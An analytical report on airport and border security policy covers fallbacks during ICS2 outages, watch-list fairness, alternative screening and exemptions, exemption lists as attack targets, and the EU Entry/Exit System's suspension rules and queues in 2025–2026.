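During an outage, airlines can't treat a missing clearance as permission to load. DG TAXUD tells them it means the risk analysis is still going on. ICS2 gives each valid filing a reference number, so an airline without one knows the system hasn't registered its data. An airline that has the number but no clearance can't tell whether the assessment is slow or a message was lost, and has to ask.

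Finnish Customs offers companies fallback procedures for some of its own systems but none for the entry declarations that go to ICS2. For those, it refers companies to the Commission's *Business continuity plan for Economic Operators* (DG TAXUD, 2024).

The US regulation contains no exception for an outage. CBP must receive the data electronically before loading, so on a strict reading the cargo has to wait. CBP can also send do-not-load orders by phone and email, because every filer must provide a number and an address that someone monitors day and night. CBP uses these contacts even when it has also sent the order electronically.

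Stopping a shipment by phone is safer than releasing one, because the person answering may mishear the waybill number or be unable to verify the caller. If an authority gives clearances by phone during an outage, staff should call back on a known number, read out the full waybill number and keep a record to compare with the system once it works again.

Extra physical screening can't fully replace the missing assessment. The data may contain evidence of a link to a plot that no scanner could detect. Staff also use the data to identify the few shipments that need enhanced screening. Without the data, an airline that wanted the same protection would have to apply enhanced screening to everything, and few warehouses could manage that for long.

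### Favours and old corrections

Passenger watch lists are open to favouritism because few people can see why a name was added or removed. Suppose a minister's office phones the head of a security agency about a relative who gets searched on every trip. The complaint may be justified, since the relative could share a name with someone on the list. But if the agency head simply orders an exemption, nobody can later tell whether it corrected an error or was a favour.

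The cargo rules offer a partial model, because the company that wants the goods to fly supplies the information and CBP decides whether to clear them. Similarly, the agency head should pass the minister's complaint to the redress office. A reviewer there should see the travel and identity data but not the caller's name, and should apply the same standard as for any other traveller. The file should record who requested the change, who approved it and on what evidence. Adding a minister's political opponent to the list should also require an independent approver.

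Auditors can then compare requests that came through officials with ordinary requests. If 60% of requests made through officials succeed within a week and 20% of ordinary requests succeed after three months, the process may be unfair. But a minister's staff may pass on only the strongest complaints, so the auditors would have to compare cases with similar evidence.

How long a correction should last depends on what it corrects. If someone was mistaken for a person on the list, the correction should not expire, because making the innocent person reapply every year would bring the error back. It should be reviewed when the identity data change, for instance after a marriage or a new passport. A decision that a listed person is no longer a risk depends on what officials knew at the time, so it should have a review date. The original entry should have one too, since it also rests on old information.

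At the review, somebody should have to give a current reason for keeping the entry. If nobody responds by the date, the case should go to a more senior reviewer with a short deadline. The agency shouldn't renew the entry automatically, but it also shouldn't delete a possibly dangerous person's record because an official was away.

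## Alternative screening and exemptions for people and goods

The usual screening machine doesn't suit every person or item. It may harm them or be unable to scan them, its use may offend someone's dignity or beliefs, or the law may forbid it. The alternative depends on the reason. Staff can use another method for an insulin pump that one machine could damage, but if no machine can scan the inside of a container, they have to rely on knowing who packed it and who has guarded it since.

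In most such cases, staff use alternative screening rather than an exemption, which would waive the examination. EU rules on liquids include both. A parent may bring a large bottle of baby food through the checkpoint, but the European Commission requires staff to screen it. Containers of up to 100 ml in a clear resealable bag, such as small bottles of shampoo, may be exempted from screening by the equipment that tests liquids for explosives.

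### Refusing the body scanner

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) lets passengers in the EU refuse a body scanner without giving a reason. Staff must tell passengers before the scan that they may refuse, and must screen those who do by another method that includes at least a hand search. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) and the European Commission's 2026 amendment leave this right unchanged.

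Passengers who accept the scan have some privacy protection. The scanner must not store images or link them to a name. If a person reviews the image, they must sit where they can't see the passenger, and the passenger may choose the reviewer's gender. Passengers who refuse the scanner can't look up exactly what the hand search involves, because most of the details are in the unpublished Implementing Decision C(2015) 8005.

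Southampton Airport says the only approved alternative to the scanner in the UK is a private "enhanced" hand search. Staff may loosen or remove some of the passenger's clothing, and the passenger may ask for a witness. In the United States, the TSA has long let most passengers choose a pat-down, though it can require some to use the scanner.

This kind of search could well be worse for somebody who refuses the scanner out of modesty. Modern scanners show staff only an outline figure, whereas in a search a stranger touches the person's body. The right to refuse is therefore more useful to people who object to the machine itself than to people who object to any close examination.

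It also depends on staffing. Suppose 1,200 passengers an hour use a checkpoint, 1% of them refuse the scanner, and each search takes five minutes (all invented figures):

1,200 × 0.01 × 5 = 60 minutes of searching per hour

A pat-down fully occupies one officer, and the airport needs both men and women on shift if passengers are to have a choice. If no officer is free, people will give up their right to alternative screening to catch their flights.

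The EU offers no similar choice at its external border. Its Entry/Exit System (EES) records the fingerprints and facial images of non-EU visitors, and anyone who refuses is denied entry, according to *EES*, from the travel site The Points Guy. Children under 12 are exempt from fingerprinting. The lack of an alternative makes some sense. A hand search can replace a body scanner because both check whether a passenger is carrying something dangerous, but it is hard to think of a substitute for a fingerprint that would show whether a visitor has returned under another name.

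### Implants, prostheses and religious dress

A walk-through metal detector creates a magnetic field, which worries some people with pacemakers. The EU's right of refusal covers only body scanners, but staff can replace the metal detector with a hand search, which is also an approved screening method. A hand-held detector wouldn't help, because it also creates a magnetic field and the European Commission doesn't accept it as a replacement for a hand search.

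A correctly working metal detector raises an alarm every time a passenger with an artificial knee walks through. The passenger may carry a hospital card that explains the alarm, but the card doesn't show that the knee is the only metal they have on them. EU rules require staff to resolve the cause of each alarm, so staff still have to examine the passenger. An officer who lets the passenger through because of the card has, probably unintentionally, granted an exemption.

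A hand search can hurt if it presses on a surgical dressing, and an officer can't feel much through the hard shell of an artificial leg. For such cases, the EU allows screeners to combine a swab for explosive traces with a hand-held metal detector, but only where they consider a hand search of that part of the body "inefficient and/or undesirable".

The rule doesn't name any conditions or garments, so the screener decides whether it applies to a turban, a baby's nappy or an insulin pump that the passenger can't take off. One officer may swab a turban while another insists that the passenger unwind it. EU rules require passengers to take off coats and jackets and let the screener ask them to remove other items "as appropriate", which can lead to the same inconsistency. Airports can make these decisions more consistent by writing down the usual cases and training staff on them. They can also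 offer a private room by default, so that passengers don't have to explain something like a colostomy bag in front of a queue.

None of these methods guarantees that the passenger will fly. If the screener still can't tell whether the passenger is carrying something prohibited, staff must screen the passenger again or refuse access.

### Animals, organs and sealed containers

An EU rule requires staff to screen an animal travelling in the cabin either as a passenger or as cabin baggage. A cat can therefore go through the metal detector in its owner's arms while the empty carrier goes through the X-ray machine. This spares the cat a dose of radiation and gives the screener a clear image of the carrier.

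For a donated kidney, the danger is mostly delay and contamination. Opening the inner packaging could ruin it, and so could a long wait for someone senior enough to decide what to do. Radioactive medicines also lose value with every minute. Fluorine-18, which hospitals use in cancer scans, has a half-life of about 110 minutes, so after a two-hour delay the share left is:

0.5^(120/110) ≈ 0.47

More than half the dose has decayed, and the hospital may have to cancel the patient's scan. The container is also hard to examine because the shielding that protects its handlers blocks X-rays.

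EU law offers several ways to deal with cargo like this. The simplest is to have the sender do the security work. An approved "known consignor", such as a hospital or a drug maker, keeps the goods secure from the time they are packed, and the airport accepts them without screening. This isn't an exemption, since the sender has applied the security controls.

If the nature of a consignment rules out all the listed screening methods, a national authority may agree to other controls but must notify the Commission. Some goods are exempt from screening altogether, but the list is in the unpublished decision, so the public can't check whether it includes organs. Exempt cargo must still be protected from tampering from the moment it is identifiable as air cargo until it is loaded, and the shipping documents must give the grounds for the exemption.

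The European Commission's 2026 rule on unreadable sealed freight applies to containers that let no particles or vapour escape, so dogs and trace swabs have nothing to detect. Carriers and agents may accept these containers from a known consignor, or from an approved reseller if the original manufacturer also meets the security requirements. Until the end of 2027, national authorities may also allow a combination of partial screening and other controls.

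Under the remaining condition, a regulated agent may pick goods for air transport from its own warehouse if the company that sent them could not have predicted that they would fly. Nobody has checked the contents, but an attacker who packed a bomb couldn't know whether it would travel by plane or truck. This protection disappears if the agent's choices become predictable, for example because goods for one customer always go by air.

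A metal-lined coffin may be unreadable on a scanner, and nobody wants to open it. If it is also airtight, the 2026 rule would probably cover it, and security would then depend mainly on the undertaker's status as a known consignor. Families can avoid the problem with ashes by choosing an urn of wood or plastic, as the TSA has long advised. Its officers won't open an urn, even if the family asks them to, and won't let one through if they can't see its contents on the scanner.

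### Diplomatic bags

A diplomatic bag may be a pouch or a whole crate. Screening machines could usually scan it, but Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations provides that it "shall not be opened or detained". The bag may contain only diplomatic documents and articles for official use, but the host country has no way to check. According to a United Nations legal note, the drafters chose the order of these two provisions so that the protection wouldn't seem to depend on the contents being lawful.

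Whether an X-ray counts as opening the bag is disputed. The legal website Just Security points out that governments negotiated the convention before anyone imagined electronic examination of diplomatic pouches. The United States treats an X-ray as a modern form of opening, even though the seal stays intact. Others have read the provision more narrowly. *The Diplomatic Bag* (1989), a law-review note, cites a 1986 article that found nothing in the convention to prevent examinations that leave the bag closed.

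The broader reading protects secrets better, since an X-ray could reveal the design of a cipher machine, but the narrower one is safer for the plane. But Article 27 doesn't require an airline to accept a bag, so an airline that can't verify one may be able to refuse it.

Officials can still check whether an item is a diplomatic bag by inspecting its seals and papers, which takes a few minutes. In 1984, a crate at London Stansted Airport was about to go onto a government plane bound for Nigeria. It had no official seals, so the authorities didn't consider it a diplomatic bag and opened it. They found a kidnapped and drugged former minister whom Nigeria wanted to put on trial.

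Consular bags, which carry consulates' correspondence, have weaker protection. An ordinance reproduced by the United Nations makes an exception where the authorities have "serious reason" to suspect the contents. Under the 1963 consular convention, they may then ask a representative of the sending country to open the bag in front of them. If that country refuses, the bag goes back. This arrangement seems better, because the sender keeps control of its secrets and the suspicious bag doesn't travel further.

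### Why the average misleads

Suppose 1% of traffic takes an alternative route that misses 50% of threats, while the other 99% takes the ordinary route, which misses 10%. The average miss rate is:

0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 10.4%

An attacker who can choose a route will take the weaker one and get through half the time. The average across the two routes is almost as good as the result for the ordinary route alone, but it applies only to an attacker who ends up on a route by chance, as most travellers do.

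The 50% figure applies only if the attacker knows which route is weaker, can get onto it, and carries the kind of threat the figure covers. Any of these conditions may not hold, and airports work to prevent each of them. Still, an airport shouldn't rely on attackers' ignorance, because every traveller who uses the route learns something about it.

The next table compares some defences, assuming that people who get extra screening go through the ordinary process instead of the weaker one.

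| Situation | Threats that get through |
|---|---|
| Attackers take routes in the same proportions as everyone else | 10.4% |
| Attacker chooses the weaker route | 50% |
| As above, but staff catch and hold 90% of people who have no right to use it | 5% |
| Attacker has a right to use it, and a random 20% of users get ordinary screening | 42% |
| Attacker has a right to use it, but the airport has cut its miss rate to 15% | 15% |

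Checking entitlement works very well against impostors. At 5%, the weaker route has become the harder one to get through, so an impostor would do better in the ordinary queue. This depends on holding the people whom staff catch. If staff just send them to the ordinary queue, 14% get through:

0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 14%

An entitlement check does not stop an attacker who is entitled, such as an employee with a valid pass. Random extra screening does apply to that person, but at a rate of 20% it helps only a little. To bring the figure down to 20%, staff would have to give ordinary screening to three-quarters of the people on the route, which would leave little reason to keep the route open.

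Improving the alternative method is the best option where it's possible. Cutting its miss rate from 50% to 15% lowers the attacker's chance of success by 35 percentage points, but lowers the average miss rate only from 10.4% to 10.05%. A manager judging from the average alone would conclude that the money was wasted.

Random checks are more useful against people who need to get through repeatedly. Take a smuggler with a full exemption, on a route where a random 20% of users get ordinary screening that catches 90% of contraband. The chance of being caught is 18% on one trip. Over ten trips it is:

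1 − 0.82^10 ≈ 86%

A bomber needs only one trip and would face the 18% chance. A checking rate that has nearly stopped smuggling by staff may therefore be far too low to stop an attack.

EU law allows such checks on trusted suppliers of goods to airport shops and restaurants to vary widely. An airport may verify a supplier by visiting it every three years or by checking deliveries at unpredictable times. The European Commission sets the minimum for delivery checks at one every three months or 20% of deliveries. For a supplier that delivers daily, one check every three months covers about one delivery in 90. That may be enough to show whether the supplier follows its procedures, but it would hardly deter someone from hiding something in a single delivery.

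### Exemption lists as targets

An exemption list attracts attackers because a single false entry can work on every trip. An attacker might forge proof of entitlement, bribe the clerk who keeps the list, break into the database, or recruit a person who is already on it. Recruitment is especially hard to detect because every entry on the list is still correct.

The officer at the checkpoint usually sees only that a pass is valid. Whether it should be valid depends on an employer or contractor that the officer has never dealt with. Suppose 80 companies can add people to a shared list, and each has a 1% chance per year that someone misuses its access. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one false entry in a year is:

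1 − 0.99^80 ≈ 55%

The list is only as secure as the most careless company that can add to it. The authority can reduce this risk by letting each company add only its own staff, requiring a second person to approve every addition, and asking the employer to confirm new entries through a separate channel. Entries should expire unless someone renews them, because people change jobs and often no one tells the list's owner.

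In the EU's database of approved cargo companies, each approval covers one site, so a company can't use it for a second warehouse. The national authority must repeat its validation at least every five years. When it withdraws an approval, it must update the database immediately, and within 24 hours at most. A company that loses its approval at noon could still be listed as approved the next morning.

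An attacker could also pose as a driver for an approved company, since the company's name on a delivery is easy to imitate. In 2025, the European Commission began requiring regulated agents to examine the outside of every consignment for signs of tampering. If the person delivering it can't show valid photo identification, the agent must reject the goods and mark them as high risk, or apply additional measures.

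The EU also keeps lists of foreign airports whose security it recognises as equivalent, so their passengers can change planes in Europe without being screened again. In 2025 the Commission removed Kangerlussuaq in Greenland after Denmark reported that the airport no longer applied the EU's standards. It also removed Ben Gurion Airport in Tel Aviv from the lists for aircraft security and for passengers and cabin bags, but kept it on the list for hold baggage. Separate lists let the Commission respond to a problem with one kind of screening without withdrawing recognition of the others.

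National authorities in the EU can also exempt categories of passengers and bags from screening for "objective reasons". They have to inform the Commission but don't need its approval, and the regulation doesn't require them to publish the categories. Publishing them would help attackers choose whom to imitate or recruit. But officials could use the secrecy to hide favours, as they can with watch lists, so an outside auditor with security clearance should see the categories and the reasons for them.

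Permission to carry a prohibited article does not exempt a person from screening. A museum courier may get consent to take an antique dagger on board, but still goes through screening like everyone else. The airline must know about the dagger in advance and keep it in a secure place.

### Who is exempt from EU biometrics

People can also disagree about who belongs on a list. According to the Council of the European Union's *EES exemptions* (2026), the United States asked member states to exempt holders of its diplomatic and official passports from fingerprinting, and its defence personnel from EES registration altogether. If the member states didn't agree by 30 January 2026, their diplomats and officials would have to be fingerprinted at a US embassy or consulate before travelling to the United States.

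The Council's presidency drafted a reply that member states could use or adapt. It distinguishes between travellers as follows.

| US traveller | Suggested answer |
|---|---|
| Diplomat posted to a mission in a Schengen state | Exempt. If registration is necessary at first entry, the state deletes the record once it has the right documents. |
| Diplomat on a short official visit | Has to register as a rule, but a state may choose to waive it |
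| Soldier with military ID and movement orders | Exempt under the NATO agreement on visiting forces |
| Civilian employee, contractor or family member on a short stay | Has to register as a rule, but a state may choose to waive it |
| Soldier or civilian on a private trip | Has to register, unless an older bilateral agreement provides otherwise |

The sharpest disagreement is over whether the exemption covers leave. The U.S. Army's *FAQ EU Entry/Exit System (EES)* (2025) gives the US position that service members assigned to a NATO country are exempt even on leave. On the Council's reading, a soldier could be exempt when travelling under orders but have to register for a weekend holiday in Paris. The border officer therefore has to establish the purpose of the trip, which a military ID doesn't show.

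It is less clear whether families and contractors are exempt. In May 2026, USAG Italy's *EES (Europe Entry and Exit System) Need to know* (2026), a notice from the US Army garrison there, listed civilian employees, contractors and officially sponsored dependants as exempt. The Council's text lets each state decide whether to exempt them, so the notice may reflect Italy's choice or only the Army's belief. The UK government's *Communique to UK service personnel and civil servants* (2025) likewise tells entitled family members that they are exempt for duty travel. The garrison also warned that border staff were registering some exempt travellers by mistake, and advised those travellers to ask to be removed from the system.

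The civil-liberties group Statewatch obtained the Council's note, and its paper *The US demands exemptions for military and diplomatic staff* calls the request hypocritical and a demand for preferential treatment. The note does point out that the United States itself records the faces of accredited EU diplomats. The US has a stronger case for soldiers under orders, since the EU accepts that the NATO agreement already covers them.

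The claim to exemption in this dispute rests on diplomatic status, and nobody argues that the fingerprint reader harms diplomats or can't read their fingers. A technical test therefore can't settle it, and no alternative method would satisfy the side that objects to registration itself. Governments have to agree on which categories of traveller are exempt, and until they do, the same person may be exempt at one border but not at another. The Council admitted that member states' practices differed and that it couldn't harmonise them before the US deadline.

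### Easy access or strict limits

Disabled and ill passengers have the strongest claim to easy access to alternative screening. They didn't choose to need an implant or a feeding tube, and they face the same problem on every trip. If staff demand proof, these passengers have to disclose medical details to strangers, and those without the right letter may miss their flights. Passengers whose faith requires a head covering can't get a doctor's note for it.

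One argument for strict limits is that an attacker can use any accommodation open to everyone, for example by claiming to have a pacemaker. Another is that alternatives take more staff time, so if many people ask for them without needing them, those who do need them wait longer.

Whether to require proof for alternative screening is disputed, and the answer depends mostly on how good the alternative is. If a careful hand search finds as much as the scanner, an attacker gains nothing by asking for it, and demanding a medical letter only burdens honest people. If the search is much weaker, a letter still doesn't help much, because letters are easy to forge. The money is better spent improving the search. Proof of entitlement makes sense for exemptions, where there is no search to improve.

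An airport can give alternative screening to anyone who asks and keep exemptions few, documented and subject to random checks. It has to test hand searches as seriously as it tests scanners, or it won't know whether they are good enough to offer so freely. Passengers could book a private search in advance so that trained staff are ready, but the airport should assign the officer only when the passenger arrives. Otherwise, an attacker could arrange to be searched by an accomplice on the staff.

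Shippers and airports can do most of the work of clearing urgent goods before an emergency. A hospital that sends organs by air can obtain approval as a known consignor, agree on seals and packaging, and give the airport a phone number that someone answers at night. When a kidney arrives at 3 a.m., staff check the seal, call the hospital on the number they already have, and confirm the reference on the box. The call takes a few minutes, and staff don't have to open the box or rely on the courier's word.

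## Switching off a screening function and working without it

Switching off a screening function affects every traveller or bag that would have gone through it, whereas letting one item, such as a kidney for transplant, bypass a scanner leaves it working for everyone else. After a shutdown, all of those travellers and bags need another way through within minutes, so the people in charge have to settle most of the details in advance.

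### From trigger to return

Suppose the software that looks for weapons in cabin bags (APIDS) gets an update, and a week later screeners notice that it no longer marks some kitchen knives. Somebody has to decide whether that is serious enough to act on. It helps to agree on a trigger in advance, such as two missed test knives in one shift, so that staff don't have to start that discussion while bags are going through. Someone on duty also needs the authority to act at 5 a.m. without finding a director first.

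That person then decides how much to switch off. If they switch off the software in only one lane, the same faulty version may keep clearing knives in the next. Switching off every detection function in the scanner also removes its explosives detection, which nobody had doubted.

The fallback, in this case screeners viewing every image, has to be ready before the software is switched off. If the screeners are not yet at their desks, either the lane halts or nobody looks for knives. The other lanes, the airlines and the authority need to know about the change, and so do passengers if they have to do anything differently.

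The airport should write down the conditions for switching the software back on before anyone switches it off. For instance, the supplier must have explained the fault, and the corrected version must have detected the knives that the faulty one missed. Without such conditions, the decision tends to depend on how long the queue is.

### Disabling, reverting or closing

The right action depends on which part of the system people have stopped trusting.

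| Action | When it fits | What keeps running | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the algorithm | The images are good, but the software misreads them | The scanner, with screeners viewing every image | It needs many more trained screeners |
| Revert to an earlier version | The fault arrived with an update | The scanner and the older software | The old version brings back its own faults |
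| Close the lane | The scanner itself is in doubt, or no fallback is ready | Nothing in that lane | The queue moves to the other lanes |

An airport can revert to the old version, which seemed to work before the update, only if it is still among those the EU has approved. Technicians may also have adjusted the scanner to suit the new version. Reverting undoes whatever the update fixed, so if the supplier released it because the old version missed a certain explosive, the airport would solve its problem with knives but start missing that explosive again.

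It also takes people who know the old software. According to ITPro's *EU sues over delays to border control biometrics*, new contractors took over in summer 2026 at eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border databases. The agency is suing the previous contractors over delays in building the Entry/Exit System (EES). If the new team had to restore a version from before the handover, it would be working with other companies' code, probably without their help.

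None of these actions corrects decisions the faulty version has already made. Most of the passengers whose bags it cleared will have flown.

### A smaller job for the same scanner

In September 2024, the EU kept a type of scanner in use but reduced the size of the liquid containers it could clear. Some airports had CT scanners approved to check liquids in large containers, so their passengers could carry full-size bottles. On 31 July, the European Commission announced that the 100 ml limit would apply again at these checkpoints from 1 September. It said the change was a precaution because of a temporary technical issue, not a response to a new threat.

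The fallback was easy to start because it was an old rule that passengers could follow while packing. The scanners continued to screen everything else for explosives. But the airports that had bought the new machines early lost much of the benefit they had paid for.

A month's notice gave airports time to change their signs and retrain staff, but it also meant the scanners kept clearing large bottles throughout August. The delay was reasonable only if the risk was small or other measures covered it. The announcement didn't describe the fault, so outsiders couldn't judge whether either was true.

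The Commission restored the function one scanner model at a time. In July 2025 it again approved a Smiths Detection scanner for larger liquid containers, and airports in Rome and Milan soon dropped their limit on container size. Other airports kept the limit, so a passenger could take a litre of sun cream on the outbound flight and have to surrender it at security on the return.

### Suspending fingerprints at the border

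The EES offers a much better documented case, although it is a border check and doesn't search anyone for weapons. It records the fingerprints and faces of non-EU visitors, and each entry and exit, to count the days they stay. A mistake can let in someone officers should have refused, or make an innocent tourist look like an overstayer. Authorities can suspend part of the check more readily than they could at a security checkpoint, because a mistake doesn't put an unscreened bag on a plane.

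The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/1534* (2025) set the rules for suspending the system, which started on 12 October 2025. The rules became stricter when the system went into full operation on 10 April 2026.

| | 12 October 2025 to 9 April 2026 | 10 April to 6 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious system or network failure, or excessive waits because of exceptional traffic | Excessive waits because of exceptional traffic |
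| Scope | Biometrics only, or the whole EES, at certain crossing points | Biometrics only, at a certain crossing point |
| Time limit | As short as possible | Six hours |
| Fallback | Passport stamps, plus an electronic record if only biometrics are off | An electronic record without biometrics |
| Notice | To the Commission and eu-LISA within six hours, and to airports and carriers where relevant | To the Commission and eu-LISA within six hours |

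The permanent EES law covers technical failures separately. Border posts store the data locally and send it to the central system later.

The second period was due to last 90 days, but would be extended by 60 days if fewer than 80% of the files created during the introduction contained biometrics. The power lasted until 6 September, so fewer than 80% evidently did.

National border authorities decided on the suspension. A Commission spokesperson said on 6 July that "there will still always have to be a check" and that only the registration of faces and fingerprints could stop (Pala 2026, Anadolu news agency).

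The regulation left these authorities a lot of discretion because it didn't define an "excessive" wait or set a minimum gap between two suspensions. A border post that suspended biometrics for six hours could notify the Commission just as it was switching them back on. The Commission could therefore use the notices to see where posts were using the power too often, but not to stop a particular suspension.

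On average, a suspension costs little security. UA.News' *Commissioner Brunner calls for airport queues to be eliminated by Christmas* reports that the EES recorded nearly 230 million entries and exits, and that about 2,000 of the people refused entry were considered a security threat. At that rate, the number of such people during a six-hour suspension at a crossing point with 1,000 travellers an hour would be:

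6,000 × 2,000 ÷ 230,000,000 ≈ 0.05

That is about one for every 19 suspensions, and the ordinary passport check would still catch some of them. But the average doesn't apply to someone who can choose when to travel.

Suspension also postpones work. The European Commission (2026) promises that travellers need only a quick verification on later visits, but a visitor whose fingerprints officers skipped has to register on the next trip instead.

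### Why the Commission refused full suspension

Airports and airlines found the narrower power too weak. Before April, border posts at most airports used partial and full suspension at peak times, but waits still regularly reached two hours, according to the trade association Airlines for Europe (A4E). When full operation began, A4E reported waits of two to three hours despite extensive use of partial suspension. One flight to the UK left without 51 passengers.

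On 1 July three industry associations wrote to the Commission's president. CAPA's *ACI EUROPE, A4E and IATA call for 'immediate intervention'* (2026) reports that they wanted member states to be able to suspend the EES whenever passenger numbers exceeded the border's capacity. In the letter, *Open Letter to President of The European Commission*, Georgoutsakou, Jankovec and Reynaert say they fully support the system's objectives.

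The Commission refused to suspend the EES. The Irish Examiner's *EU rejects suspending 'not perfect' biometric border controls despite 20 'difficult spots'* reports that EU officials admitted the system was "not perfect" but called full suspension "not needed" and "not possible". They argued that the EES couldn't operate in only some countries and that suspension might strand travellers at borders, according to IamExpat's *Summer delays expected at airports as EU rejects calls to pause EES*, which cites the Guardian.

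Switching off the EES in only some countries leaves its records incomplete. If officers in Rome register a tourist on arrival and she flies home from an airport where the whole EES is off, the system has no record of her leaving, and after 90 days she looks like an overstayer. Until April, the exit stamp in her passport would have been evidence that she had left, and the regulation told authorities to disregard the automatic list of overstayers. But officers stopped stamping passports on 10 April, according to eu-LISA's *Carriers Working Group of 14 April 2026* (2026), and the instruction to disregard the list expired at the same time. To avoid such errors, anyone who switched off the recording would also have had to switch off everything that relied on the records.

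The law was also an obstacle, because the power to suspend the whole system had expired in April and restoring that power would presumably have taken a new law.

The "not needed" claim is harder to defend. The officials counted 20 difficult spots among 1,500 crossing points, just over 1%, but an airport handles far more people than a quiet road crossing. *Ευρωπαϊκά σύνορα*, a Greek news report from ekriti.gr, cites an analysis by the Financial Times and the data company Qsensor in which the average wait rose from 60 minutes in July 2025 to 120 a year later at Frankfurt, and from 31 minutes to 60 at Munich.

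Most travellers had much shorter waits. Biometric Update's *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks* cites a survey by the British travel association Abta in which half of those who had used the EES reported waiting less than 30 minutes, and 87% less than an hour. The survey covers quiet days as well as peaks, so it doesn't contradict the airports' accounts. Together, the figures support strong relief at a few places for a few hours, but not switching the system off everywhere.

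The Commission also blamed long-standing shortages of staff and space. Travel Extra's *NO suspension of new EES immigration rules despite queue complaints* also reports that some holiday airports lack the floor space to register thousands of people at once. But the EES worsened the effects of those shortages. The airline association IATA, quoted by ekriti.gr, says a passport check that used to take 20 to 25 seconds now takes about 90. At that rate, an officer who could check about 160 people an hour can check only 40.

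### After the flexibility ended

Nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, asked for an extension. The EU border agency Frontex confirmed there would be none, according to *No more opt-outs for airport queues* (Corry, 2026). On 6 September, *EU border checks tighten as EES emergency flexibility expires TODAY* (Corry, 2026) reported little early disruption, with an average wait of 13 minutes, although queues in Prague reached two and a half hours.

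The extension seems to have happened anyway. The Gibraltar Chronicle's *Nine countries delay full EES checks amid technical problems* relays a Sunday Times report that France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Greece, Malta, Portugal, Italy and Switzerland told the Commission they wouldn't fully enforce the controls until the technical problems were fixed. The Commission reportedly agreed informally, with no apparent time limit. It declined to comment.

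Later accounts differ on the terms. ITPro gives January as the end date, and the Mexican travel site Invertour, in *Alarma encendida por deficiencias en el sistema biométrico de entrada en Europa*, also expects strict enforcement from January 2027. Biometric Update describes a power to suspend biometric registration temporarily, but the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports in *Problemy z EES. Dziewięć państw może czasowo wrócić do ręcznych kontroli granicznych* that the nine countries may return to checking and stamping passports by hand.

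The difference matters to travellers because the system can still count their days of stay automatically from a record without fingerprints, whereas somebody has to read a stamp to count them. The legal basis is also uncertain. The Schengen Borders Code lets countries relax border checks under certain conditions, but in February IATA (2026) and other industry bodies said it was unclear whether this would allow enough flexibility.

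If these reports are right, the deadline made suspension harder to control. Until 6 September, a suspension needed a stated reason, ended after six hours and had to be reported to Brussels. The informal arrangement may have none of these safeguards.

The technical faults give the nine countries a good reason to hold back, because making people queue for a fingerprint that then gets lost adds nothing to security. The Sunday Times reported that some border posts collected fingerprints that never reached the central system, and that officers elsewhere couldn't open a traveller's existing file and had to register the person again.

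On 12 October, airports and airlines asked for a permanent power to suspend part of the EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) when waits become excessive, according to CAPA's *ACI EUROPE and A4E call for 'immediate' EES operational changes* (2026). Governments could use this power instead of hiring officers. UA.News reports that Magnus Brunner, the EU's migration commissioner, thinks governments had enough time to prepare. A permanent power would be safer if the law defined an excessive wait in minutes and made each crossing point publish for how many hours it had suspended the check. Travellers and auditors could then see whether suspensions were limited to emergencies or had become routine.

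### How a short fault makes a long queue

Suppose 1,000 people an hour arrive at a checkpoint that can handle 1,100. A fault cuts its capacity to 660, the same 60% of normal that Cologne/Bonn had after its shutdown. The queue then grows by:

1,000 − 660 = 340 people an hour

After two and a half hours, 850 people are waiting. When full capacity returns, the checkpoint handles only 100 more people an hour than arrive, so if arrivals continue at the same rate, clearing the queue takes:

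850 ÷ 100 = 8.5 hours

If the fault starts at 7 a.m. and staff fix it at 9:30, the queue still lasts until 6 p.m., because every hour at reduced capacity adds 3.4 hours of recovery. The wait is tolerable once capacity returns, at about 46 minutes for someone who joins at 9:30, but the supervisor sees a full hall all day.

Skipping or rushing checks clears the queue sooner. If officers spend 10% less time on each person after the repair, capacity rises to about 1,220 people an hour and the queue disappears in under four hours instead of eight and a half. This can happen without anyone announcing it or even deciding to do it. Officers look at images a little faster, and because nearly everyone is harmless, nothing seems to go wrong. The result may be a poor fingerprint at a border or a missed weapon at a security checkpoint.

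Reserve staff provide the same relief without the risk. If they can handle an extra 100 people an hour from the start of the fault, the queue reaches 600 instead of 850 and clears three hours after the repair. If they arrive only when the fault is over, the queue takes 4.25 hours to clear. A small team in the building therefore helps more than a larger one that needs half a day to get there.

Slower admission keeps the hall from becoming dangerously crowded, but by itself it doesn't shorten the total wait. If the airport holds back 500 of the 850 people, the queue in the hall is shorter, but those 500 have to wait somewhere else. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Europa wciąż niegotowa na EES*, some passengers after September had to stay on their planes until there was room in the terminal, which also affected air traffic control and flight schedules.

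Delaying flights works when it moves people to a quieter time. If arrivals fall to 500 an hour after lunch, the checkpoint has spare capacity for 600 people an hour and can clear 850 in less than an hour and a half. For departing passengers, a later take-off also removes the main reason to rush the check. According to The Leader's *Ryanair Chief Brands EU Border System Rollout a ‘Shambles’* (2026), more than 100 people reportedly missed an easyJet flight from Milan Linate to Manchester in April. A checkpoint supervisor can't normally hold a plane, so the airport and its airlines have to agree beforehand who can ask for a delay and how long it may last.

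Brussels Airport has a queue even when nothing is broken. UA.News, relaying Politico, reports that its border hall can process 500 to 600 passengers from outside the Schengen area an hour, while on busy days nearly 3,500 arrive between 6 and 10 a.m. Even if they came at a steady rate, the number still waiting at 10 would be:

3,500 − 4 × 600 = 1,100, or 3,500 − 4 × 500 = 1,500

The last passengers would wait about two to three hours. Actual waits reached five hours, probably because flights arrived in bunches or processing in the hall was sometimes slower.

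The Belgian interior minister's office says police staff all 12 desks. At 90 seconds a check, 12 desks can handle 480 people an hour, close to the airport's figure. More officers wouldn't help without more desks or gates. The airport is testing new e-gates and kiosks where travellers can register in advance.

IATA (2026) wants border authorities to suspend EES checks "before queues get too long". Acting early makes sense because waiting an hour to suspend checks can lead to several hours of delays later. But the regulation allowed suspension only when waits became excessive, and officers who act on a forecast will sometimes skip fingerprinting to prevent a queue that would never have formed. IATA also points out that airlines publish their schedules well in advance, so a border force should first try using those schedules to roster more officers.

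### When nobody practises the fallback

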